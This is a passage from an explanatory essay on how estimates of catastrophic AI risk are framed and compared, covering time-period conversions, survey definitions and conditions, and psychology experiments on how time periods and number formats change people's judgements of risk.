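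A simple formula covers a more gradual spread of possible rates. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) give it in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, where they credit it to Sozou and apply it to a different problem, the chance that a promised reward never arrives. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with average k, so that low rates are more plausible than high ones, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt). With an average rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 50%, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 1%. Converting an average annual rate with the ordinary formula therefore overstates the danger over long periods. Converting the 50% total back to an annual rate gives 0.69%, which understates the danger now.

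Survival is strong evidence that a risk is low only if it has lasted a long time compared with how long the danger would typically take to strike. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes would wipe out humanity at a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, based partly on how long mammal species usually last. Advanced AI has no such record, and by the formula above, five safe years would lower an average rate of 1% only to about 0.95%. Even those years would be weak evidence if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

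Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence at all, because of the bias that the Brookhaven safety analysis overlooked. They call the catastrophes that nobody could have survived to record the *anthropic shadow*. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He reasons that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and the absence of past catastrophes should make them think the rate is low, even if they could not easily have seen anything else. The dispute matters for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it makes little difference to AI at present because a few years of survival would barely change the estimate on either view.

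Tests could provide evidence faster than waiting. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system's chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Its chance of failing a safety test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A single pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, even if the system had become no safer. Bostrom warns that such tests can identify terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

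### Different events

Converting two figures to the same time period doesn't make them comparable if they refer to different events. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. The ratio between the two forecasts varied by group and date. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, but for 2030 it was only about 6%. For superforecasters the proportions were 18% and 1%. Dividing a catastrophe forecast by four to estimate extinction would be roughly right only for the AI experts' 2100 forecasts.

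The MIT study of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), uses a much broader event, and its figures are much higher. Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm for each risk in their field, covering the next five years. They could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On the assumption that companies and governments took no further measures specific to AI, 18 of the risks came out at 10% or more for the top level, "catastrophic". The highest were AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%).

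A 21.5% chance over five years is 4.7% a year, more than twenty times the LEAP rate for the same period, even assuming rapid progress. But MIT's definition also counts financial losses and harms such as the collapse of democracy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would exceed MIT's $100 billion threshold, though AI would cause only part of the losses. Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

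The 18 figures also cannot be added together to find the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they were different routes to the same disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

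Answers to another LEAP question show that the definitions do not explain everything. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that the smaller harm (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage), if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of it happening by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031. LEAP's threshold is far lower than MIT's for deaths (50 rather than a million) and the same for financial damage, so on those two measures its figure should be higher. Yet it is lower than the MIT figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the gap may come from harms such as democratic collapse, which LEAP's question did not include. The rest must come from the conditions, the people surveyed or the way the researchers summarised their answers.

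### Different conditions

Many estimates depend on a condition that people often drop when they quote them. The MIT experts also gave figures for a world in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. Only five risks stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions of both worlds short, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

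Growiec and Prettner show how much a condition can matter by breaking p(doom) into four steps. They write p₁ for the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a given period, p₂ for the chance that it then takes over, p₃ for the chance that its aims conflict with human welfare, and p₄ for the chance that an AI with good aims later goes wrong and resists correction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

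Someone with no idea about any of these might set all four at 50%, which gives a p(doom) of 19%. The same person would say 37.5% if asked to assume that such AI arrives, and 75% if asked to assume that it takes over. All three figures follow from the same beliefs, so a headline that compared one person's 19% with another's 75% could report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

To remove a condition from an estimate, a reader needs to know how likely the condition is. The audience at the Harvard book talk had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose one listener put the risk at 60% on that assumption, but thought there was an even chance that governments would intervene and cut it to 10%. That person's overall estimate would be 35%. Kestin and Soares did not ask how likely intervention was, so nobody can make this adjustment for the audience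 as a whole, and it could be large. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, although one restricted release would not impede the whole industry.

Nobody can combine LEAP's slow and rapid figures into one forecast without a probability for each scenario. The panel's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress can't be used as one, because the question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to say so and still think the scenario much more or less likely than 23%. After a reader pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, the institute changed its report to match the original question.

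### Different people and different averages

Groups also differ in ways that no single correction can remove. Superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament, but they gave a higher estimate than the experts for LEAP's smaller event, 70% against 62%. The median member of the public gave 35%. Scaling up every superforecaster estimate to match the experts on extinction would therefore give the wrong result for the LEAP event.

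LEAP reports medians, while the MIT study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Each expert in the MIT study rated only the risks in their own field, so the 24 figures come from different groups of people. The ranking changed when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns.

The Harvard survey shows how the answer format can exaggerate a change. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each as its value. The median could therefore only stay the same or jump to another midpoint, and it rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. None of the ten who described themselves as experts on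 the subject moved up. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree, because Kestin chaired the conversation and Soares gave the talk, which argued that AI threatens human extinction.

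## Experiments on the time period

Correctly converting a risk from one time period to another does not change the risk, but people may still react differently to the new figure. Psychologists have tested this with driving, floods and illness by giving some people the risk over a short period and others the risk over a long one. Most of the experiments measured worry or what people said they would do. One of the oldest also included questions about compulsory safety measures, and it is still the closest test of whether the time period affects support for regulation.

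### One trip or a lifetime of driving

In the 1970s most American motorists knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them, and advertising campaigns had not changed this. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), blamed the habit of thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, the chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. Those odds give a driver little reason to wear a belt, and after each safe trip the driver sees that a belt would have made no difference. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of dying is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury about 33%.

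An earlier experiment by the same researchers gave evidence that people neglect unlikely losses. Players of a farm-management game could insure against five natural hazards. Each policy cost $500, slightly more than the average loss it covered. When a hazard had a 1 in 4 chance of striking and would have cost $1,980, 73% of players bought the insurance. When a hazard had a 1 in 500 chance and would have lost them the farm, only 33% did. If people ignore dangers whose probability seems close to zero, giving the probability over a longer period might make the same danger seem worth acting on.

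To test this with seat belts, the researchers recruited 38 men and 41 women, most of them students, through the University of Oregon's newspaper. They randomly gave one group the risks of death and injury per trip and the other the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Beforehand, the groups reported similar belt use and similar opinions of belts. Afterwards, 10% of the per-trip group (4 of 41) thought the information would change their use of belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. In the per-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

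A gap of 24 percentage points would matter a great deal in a debate about regulation, but the time period may not explain all of it, because the two groups also read different arguments. The per-trip group read that the chance of harm was so small that wearing a seat belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that the chances were so high that belts were "quite important". People who have just read that a precaution is pointless may oppose a law requiring it, whatever risk figure they are given. Separating the two influences would have taken two more groups, one with per-trip figures and the argument for belts, and one with lifetime figures and the argument against them.

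The sample was also small, with about 40 people in each group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to about 44 points. Slovic and colleagues later showed everyone both statements, and 80% found the lifetime one more convincing, but the two statements again differed in their arguments as well as their numbers.

The researchers called the study exploratory and doubted that the new attitudes would last, because people would keep making safe trips. They thought strictly enforced laws, or devices such as air bags that need no effort from the driver, might be the only way to protect most motorists.

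### Floods over one year and over 30

Experiments on floods better separate the effect of the time period from that of the argument. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports three studies of how people judge the danger of flooding. People who read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than those who read about the risk in one year.

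The group averages are available second-hand in *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*, a student presentation by Yadav that reproduces the paper's results. In the first study, 177 people each read one of four descriptions of the same danger and rated how risky it would be to live in a certain place. Higher ratings mean more perceived risk.

| Description of the flood risk | Average rating | People |
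|---|---|---|
| On average, a flood every 100 years | 3.59 | 51 |
| A 1% probability each year | 2.72 | 39 |
| A 33% probability within 40 years | 3.91 | 46 |
| A 55% probability within 80 years | 3.71 | 41 |

Yadav does not say how long the rating scale was, so the gaps are easier to judge against the spread of the answers, which had a standard deviation of about 1.2 in every group. Ratings for the yearly and 40-year figures therefore differed by about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment that changes a single sentence.

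When the period increased from 40 years to 80, the rating fell slightly, although the stated probability rose from 33% to 55%. Chance could easily explain the fall. The description with no percentage, a flood every 100 years, also scored much higher than 1% a year. So the experiment shows less about long periods in general than about the yearly percentage, which seemed reassuring compared with every alternative. People may treat 1% as close to zero, and both 33% and 55% as a real possibility.

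The second study was much larger, with 1,558 people, and compared a 1% probability in one year with a 26% probability in 30 years. Without a graph, the average rating was 3.36 for the one-year figure and 3.77 for the 30-year figure. With a graph, both ratings were slightly lower, but the gap was about the same. The gap was about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a third of that in the first study, and is probably the better estimate because the sample was so much larger. Keller and colleagues also found that people's experience of floods influenced how they interpreted the figures.

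In the third study, 92 people saw photographs of either houses in a flooded region or neutral scenes before reading about the risk. The flood photographs raised the average rating of the one-year risk from 2.22 to 2.95. But people who saw the neutral photographs and read the 30-year figure gave an average rating of 3.38, so changing the period had a larger effect than showing the flood photographs. Each group had only 22 to 24 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

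A later series of six experiments tested whether quoting risk over a longer period affects decisions as well as ratings of danger, using insurance choices with real money at high stakes. The experiments also addressed the concern that a run of safe trips could weaken the effect of learning about lifetime risk. People who make the same choice repeatedly and see the result each time often rely on that experience instead of the probabilities they read at the start. Because floods are rare, they usually come to see insurance as a waste. But the effect of quoting the total risk over a longer period stayed the same size when people learned from experience. The experiments measured insurance purchases, so they do not show whether a long-period figure also increases support for laws.

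### How people add up repeated risks

One explanation for these results is that people who hear a yearly rate don't work out the total. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* by asking people to judge cumulative flood risk and make choices about insurance. The judgements fell into two clusters, with one group severely underestimating the total risk and the other moderately overestimating it. The underestimators also made riskier choices.

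Two simple mistakes would produce this pattern. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Someone who ignores the period will answer about 1%, which is far too low, while someone who adds up the yearly figures will answer 30%, which is only a little too high.

If the audience contains both kinds of people, a yearly rate leaves the two groups with different beliefs about the danger, and the underestimators are much further from the truth. A speaker who states the total does the arithmetic for both groups. This helps only if the speaker's arithmetic is right, and for AI that arithmetic often assumes that the rate stays constant.

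Patients can misunderstand a risk when their doctor leaves out the time period. In *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a paper on explaining risks to patients, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) give as their main recommendation for a single event to say who the figure covers and over what time. A patient with pre-diabetes who hears only that "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" may take this as a lifetime risk when the doctor means 10% every year, which at a constant rate is a 65% chance over ten years. The advice is a consensus among fourteen specialists, not a systematic review, but people who hear a p(doom) with no time period are in much the same position as the patient.

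### When "every day" is more alarming

Some experiments found the opposite effect. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, predicted that a short period would alarm people more because it makes a danger feel close. They relied on *construal level theory*, which holds that people think about near events in concrete terms and distant ones in abstract terms. For example, people talk about starting a new life when they are moving into a new apartment next year, but about packing boxes when the move is tomorrow.

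In the first study, 46 students read about mononucleosis, an illness spread by kissing. Half read an article that described the risks as occurring every day, and half read one that described them as occurring every year. Neither version gave numbers. Students who read "every day" put their own chance of catching the illness at 22% on average, while those who read "every year" put it at about 5%. The two groups gave similar figures for the average undergraduate, 26% and 21%. So students who read "every year" thought the illness was mostly a danger to other people.

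In a second study, 64 students read an article about radiation from mobile phones. Those who read "every day" put their own risk at 68%, and those who read "every year" put it at 26%. The yearly group was more willing to learn about the problem when the article recommended easy precautions, such as using a hands-free device, than harder ones, such as keeping calls short. The difficulty of the precautions made no difference in the daily group.

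The third study, with 153 students, tested the theory more demandingly, using heart disease. If a short period makes whatever it describes feel closer, it should also make good news more reassuring. Some students read about people succumbing to the disease and others about people avoiding it. The daily wording raised the estimate of lifetime risk among those who read about people succumbing (56%, against 42% with the yearly wording) and lowered it among those who read about people avoiding the disease (34% against 42%).

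Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, suspected that these results arose because Chandran and Menon's articles gave no figures, only the phrase "a significant number of people". If readers imagine roughly the same number either way, say 100, the daily version implies 36,500 deaths a year and the yearly version implies 100. The reversal for good news also fits this explanation, because a significant number of people escaping heart disease every day means far more escapes than the same number every year. On this reading, the two groups believed different facts, so the result is not a framing effect in the strict sense. Chandran and Menon acknowledged that readers might have used the period to guess what "a significant number" meant.

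They also had some evidence for their own explanation. Part of the third study replaced "every day" and "every year" with "tomorrow" and "a year from now", which do not multiply the number of victims in the same way, and the pattern of answers was similar. Nearness in time may therefore matter when people have no figures, though the missing number probably explains part of the effect's size in the first two studies.

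Bonner and Newell tested the two influences against each other by giving 48 Australian students the death counts for eleven causes and asking them to rate the risk from each. The counts were either daily, such as "100 people die every day from cancer", or yearly, such as 36,500 every year. Each student rated one version, then the other about a week later. The daily version should seem worse if nearness matters most, while the yearly version should seem worse if people react mainly to the size of the number and neglect the period.

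On average, all eleven causes of death seemed worse to the students when the figures were yearly rather than daily. On a scale from 0 to 25, the average rating was 14.5 for yearly figures and 13.2 for daily ones. The difference was half a point for cancer and more than three points for road accidents (6 deaths a day or 2,200 a year). This is a small effect, given that the yearly numbers were about 365 times larger. It also wasn't universal, as 18 of the 48 students gave higher average ratings to the daily version. Bonner and Newell suggest that people who are less comfortable with numbers may pay more attention to the words "every day". Printing the number or the period in bold made no difference.

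### A nearer danger with a lower probability

The newest experiment, *The impact of temporal framing of breast cancer risk on perceptions* (Stoffel, Natale and von Wagner, 2025), included 1,052 women in England aged 40 to 50. Half read that 1 woman in 69 is diagnosed with breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 50, and the other half read that 1 in 29 is diagnosed between 60 and 70. The women who read about their own age group thought the risk was closer in time, as the researchers intended. But they did not regard the disease as more serious, and they were no more willing to examine their breasts regularly or to read more about doing so, which about 60% of each group chose to do.

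The nearer risk was also less than half as likely as the later one, because breast cancer becomes more common with age and the researchers wanted to give accurate figures. Women who weighed both nearness and probability might have found the two messages equally worrying, but so might women who ignored both, and the result can't distinguish between these possibilities. Stoffel and colleagues think the change in probability is a likely reason they did not find the effect that earlier studies had reported.

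The choice of questions may also have hidden an effect. The women rated how serious the health consequences of breast cancer are, which doesn't depend on whether the chance of getting it is 1 in 69 or 1 in 29, but they did not estimate how likely they were to get it. Most also said they would examine themselves once a month whichever message they had read, which left little room for a better message to change their plans. Still, with more than 500 women in each group, the experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect on the answers collected.

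### Why the results differ

The researchers changed different things when they changed the period, so these results look contradictory if every experiment is a test of short periods against long ones.

| Subject | Shorter or nearer version | Longer or later version | Which had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 in 3.5 million chance of death per trip | About 1% over 40,000 trips | Longer, but with a different argument attached |
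| Floods | 1% in one year | 26% in 30 years | Longer |
| Mononucleosis | "Every day", no number | "Every year", no number | Shorter |
| Causes of death | 100 cancer deaths a day | 36,500 cancer deaths a year | Longer, slightly |
| Breast cancer | 1 in 69 between ages 40 and 50 | 1 in 29 between ages 60 and 70 | No significant difference |

In the flood experiments, the danger was the same in both versions and started immediately. Only the period and its probability changed, and people worried more when the probability was larger. The deaths experiment also held the danger constant, but gave people a count of victims instead of a probability. The breast cancer experiment compared two different dangers, each over ten years, so it tested the effect of when a risk arrives rather than the length of the period. The shorter period had the stronger effect in the mononucleosis experiment, which gave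 no number.

The choice between describing a risk of extinction from AI as "1% a year" and as "10% in ten years" most resembles the one tested in the flood experiments. Judging by those experiments, the ten-year figure would probably worry people more, though the difference might be modest, as it was in the largest flood study. The comparison is imperfect because people can picture a flooded house, and some have lived in one, whereas nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. A homeowner can also buy insurance, while a person worried about extinction mostly has to rely on companies and governments.

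The experiments are harder to apply to forecasts for different dates. The median expert in the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, assuming rapid progress. The later date has the larger number, and larger numbers raised concern in the flood studies. But a listener may take "by 2100" to mean that the danger is decades away, and dismiss it for the reason construal level theory gives. This conflict did not arise in the flood studies, because a house that may flood within 30 years may also flood this winter. Saying "10% by 2100, including 1% by 2030" would tell people about both the near-term and the long-term risk, though nobody has tested that wording either.

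### Polls about AI over different periods

Pollsters have asked about human extinction caused by AI over 10, 20, 50 and 100 years. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, the research group whose message tests MacAskill cited, asked American adults about both 10 and 50 years. About 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50. The Australian pollster Roy Morgan asked about the next 20 years in October 2025.

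Any extinction within 10 years is also an extinction within 50, so the answer for the longer period should be at least as high. The rise from 9% to 22% in the American poll is therefore not evidence of a framing effect. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% a decade should say almost 10% for 50 years, and might well move from "unlikely" to "moderately likely" without being influenced by the wording. To find a framing effect, a researcher would have to know what each person believes about the risk over time and show that their answers do not fit those beliefs.

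Adding a time limit sometimes hardly changes answers. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median stayed at 5% when the question included a 100-year limit. This comparison is the nearest thing to an experiment on the time period of an AI risk, because different respondents saw different versions of the question. But the respondents were experts giving their own probabilities, so the comparison cannot show how the public would react to a probability stated by someone else.

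Polls from different organisations also differ in other ways. An American poll from 2023 and an Australian one from 2025 were conducted in different countries more than two years apart, and in that time AI systems improved enormously and people saw much more news about them. Pollsters also word their questions differently. One may ask how likely extinction is, while another asks whether AI presents a risk of it, and a person who puts the chance at 1% could truthfully say both that it is very unlikely and that the risk exists. The answer options matter too, because a respondent can tick "moderately likely" without having a percentage in mind. Polls taken after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 also differ from earlier ones because they followed weeks of unusual publicity. If more people said "yes" to a 20-year question than to a 50-year one, any of these differences could be responsible.

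Asking the same person about two periods in a row can exaggerate their sensitivity to time. Seeing "10 years" followed by "50 years" reminds people that the second answer should be higher. Someone who saw only one question would have nothing to compare it with, and might give the same answer whichever period it mentioned. A pollster could avoid this by randomly assigning each person one period.

No published experiment appears to have told randomly assigned groups about the same AI risk over different time periods and then measured their concern or their support for regulation. The evidence that the time period affects support for a law therefore comes from 79 people in Oregon who read about seat belts, and each figure they saw came with an argument.

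The main difficulty in running such an experiment would be choosing the figures. Researchers could tell people that the risk is 1.05% a year, 10% over ten years or 41% over fifty, but these match only if the danger is the same every year, which many people worried about AI do not believe. Using a panel's published forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 would avoid that assumption. Those three statements would be accurate but would describe different amounts of danger, so a difference in support might be a reasonable response to the facts. Researchers would need both versions to study both the effect of the time period alone and the response to published forecasts. Each version would also have to leave out advice about what to do, so that a change in support could come only from the figure.

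## Experiments on denominators and number formats

The same probability can be written as 0.1%, 1 in 1,000 or 10 in 10,000. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction from AI in two different ways, their typical answers differed by a factor of 600,000.

### Two per cent or 1 in 30 million

The institute surveyed the public to compare their answers with those of the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. It recruited 912 American college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them for the probability of the same disasters. Their median answers for 2100 fell between those of the other two groups. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that this made him wonder whether it had been worth asking the specialists at all.

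The institute went back to the same group and showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each disaster.

| Median estimate for 2100 | AI extinction | Extinction from any cause |
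|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% |
| Experts | 3% | 6% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 2% | 5% |
| Public, shown examples and asked for 1 in X | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

With 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 280. A government that put the public's estimate into a cost-benefit analysis would reach opposite conclusions depending on which survey it used.

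The comparison between AI and other dangers changed much less. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. This is only suggestive, because the two medians can come from different people, but it is what you would expect if people had a rough idea of how AI compares with other threats and very little idea of how likely any of them is.

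### What could explain the gap

The follow-up survey changed the number format and added the list of examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the answers, although people often cite the result as an effect of the format alone. Respondents had also already answered the question once, and when they saw it again with a list of rare events, they may reasonably have suspected that their first answer was too high.

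One explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. People who had just read about chances of 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million might naturally answer in the millions. They could also reasonably take such a list as a hint about what sort of answer the researchers expect. Karger described some evidence for anchoring. When the institute removed the lowest probability from the list and asked again, several people gave the lowest number still on it. They may have been badly calibrated, as Karger said, or they may have meant that the risk was very low without having a particular number in mind.

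The percentage question could have distorted answers in the other direction. The percentages people see in daily life, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, mostly lie between 5 and 95, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. Errors near the bottom of the scale also tend to go upwards. A person who believes the chance is one in a million can't go much lower by mistake, but can easily go thousands of times higher. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* discusses this as an "end-of-scale effect", which pulls estimates of rare events towards 50%. The 1-in-X format leaves as much room to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

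The graduates' other answers give mixed support to this idea. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030, also given as a percentage, was 0.001%, so at least half of them were willing to write a very small percentage. But their median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher. Some may have expected the danger to grow that fast. Others may have switched from decimals to the smallest whole number once the event seemed at all possible.

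A third possibility is that most people had no settled belief about the probability of human extinction and made up a number when asked. Karger suspects that people who give a low figure often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers in its 2023 poll, and 66% of American adults said that human extinction from AI was "not at all likely" within ten years, while 46% said so for fifty years. Someone who chose that answer could plausibly write either 1% or 1 in 30 million if asked for a number.

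Which number, if either, to quote as the public's view depends on which explanation is right. If the examples pulled the answers down, the 2% is closer to what people believed. If the percentage scale pushed them up, 1 in 30 million is closer. If people had no settled belief, neither number describes one, and a headline that the public puts the risk at 2% would report an estimate the survey created.

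### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to four groups and asking each person only once. The institute's two surveys cover two of the four combinations.

| | Without rare examples | With rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | First survey: 2% | Not asked |
| Answer as 1 in X | Not asked | Follow-up: 1 in 30 million |

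If the examples caused the low answers, both groups that saw them would give tiny answers, whichever format they used. If the format caused them, both 1-in-X groups would give tiny answers, with or without the examples. The examples and the format could also reinforce each other, so that only the combination the institute used would produce numbers as low as 1 in 30 million.

Readers suggested such experiments in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), a post introducing the tournament report. One reader proposed showing some people the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%, and showing others only fairly common events in the 1-in-X format, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. That reader expected the examples to matter more than the format, while another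 expected the 1-in-X format to lower the answers even with very few examples.

Comparing the four groups would not show whether people had a settled belief. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question a few weeks later and see how much their answers changed. They could also check whether each person's answers were consistent. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million but says it is more likely than being killed by lightning has misunderstood at least one of the two probabilities.

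Even a clear result would not show whether the examples had distorted people's judgement or improved it. Telling someone the odds of death by lightning may pull their answer towards an irrelevant number, or it may teach them how to use an unfamiliar scale. Karger demonstrated the second possibility to the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez. Asked for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of death by lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. So an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it. One guess by one person proves little, though, and the method worked partly because Rodriguez could compare two ordinary causes of death.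 People can't use a similar comparison to work out whether AI is more or less likely to end humanity than lightning is to kill them.

### Experts and superforecasters

A member of the institute's staff, replying in the same comments, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less than the public. Most of the experts had already thought about the subject, so the question would influence their answers less, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than other educated people. The staff member added that the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised everyone at the institute.

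The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but asked how much weaker the effect would be for superforecasters. The original gap was almost six orders of magnitude, so an effect a thousand times weaker could still change their estimates several hundredfold. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the 1-in-X question on either group.

Superforecasters did use the bottom of the percentage scale. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of up to 100 billion, excluding zeros. The experts are harder to judge, because the tournament's background material on AI may have anchored their answers. It listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median in the first round, before they had seen one another's arguments, was 6%. However, the superforecasters read the same material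 and began at 0.5%, which is evidence against the experts having simply copied the list. The list may also have lowered some answers. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and did not want to go beyond it.

Evidence from another profession suggests that expertise only partly protects people from the effects of format. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians gave lower estimates when the response scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, and teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect.

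The answer scale influenced these clinicians even though they were working within their own field. But they were judging patients they had just read about, while many of the AI experts had published or debated their estimates for years. An expert who has told colleagues "5%" many times will probably convert it to 1 in 20 if a survey asks for odds. The two answers would then agree, though the 5% may have started as a guess on a percentage scale.

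### Wording in the survey of AI researchers

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues changed the description of the event but kept the answer format the same, letting everyone type in any number. The median answer was 5% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question about AI advances, and 10% among those whose question gave the cause as a "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

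The control question covers only extinctions that happen because people cannot control AI. The general question also covers extinctions that AI advances cause in other ways, such as by helping somebody build a weapon. The probability for the control question should therefore be the same or lower, not twice as high. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory* (1994) offers an explanation. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, so a description that spells out how something could happen can seem more likely than a general one that includes it. "Future AI advances" could bring to mind better translation software as easily as a disaster, while "inability to control" suggests how a disaster could happen.

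Some researchers may also have read the narrower question as asking how likely extinction would be if people could not control AI. That figure could be higher without contradicting their other answer. The medians probably exaggerate the difference too, because people favour round numbers and a few answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at about 16% and 19%.

A doubling is much smaller than the 600,000-fold gap in the public surveys, but that doesn't show that AI researchers are that much more consistent. Grace and colleagues did not show respondents a list of rare events or ask for odds, which is the treatment that changed the public's answers. Their result shows only that a few words about the cause can change the typical answer by several percentage points among people who work on AI.

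Asking people to choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank can also influence their answers. Kestin and Soares list this among the likely reasons their Harvard audience gave a much higher probability than the researchers did. They did not vary the format, so it is unclear how much of the difference it caused.

### Better ways to ask about tiny probabilities

The institute knew before the tournament that ordinary forecasting methods were poorly suited to extreme risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock pointed out that forecasters get feedback on their accuracy only slowly. Karger later said that the tournament had used the standard way of asking for probabilities, largely without considering whether it worked for very small ones.

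Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, explains why small probabilities are hard to measure. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it. A survey on human extinction makes people think about it, so the survey may raise the estimates it records.

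Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, society should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, thought forecasters would mostly overestimate such risks. Someone who really believes a risk is 0.000001% might easily write 0.001%, because that already sounds extremely unlikely, but few people would make the opposite mistake. If so, the policy would mean taking precautions against many risks that are a thousand times smaller than they appear.

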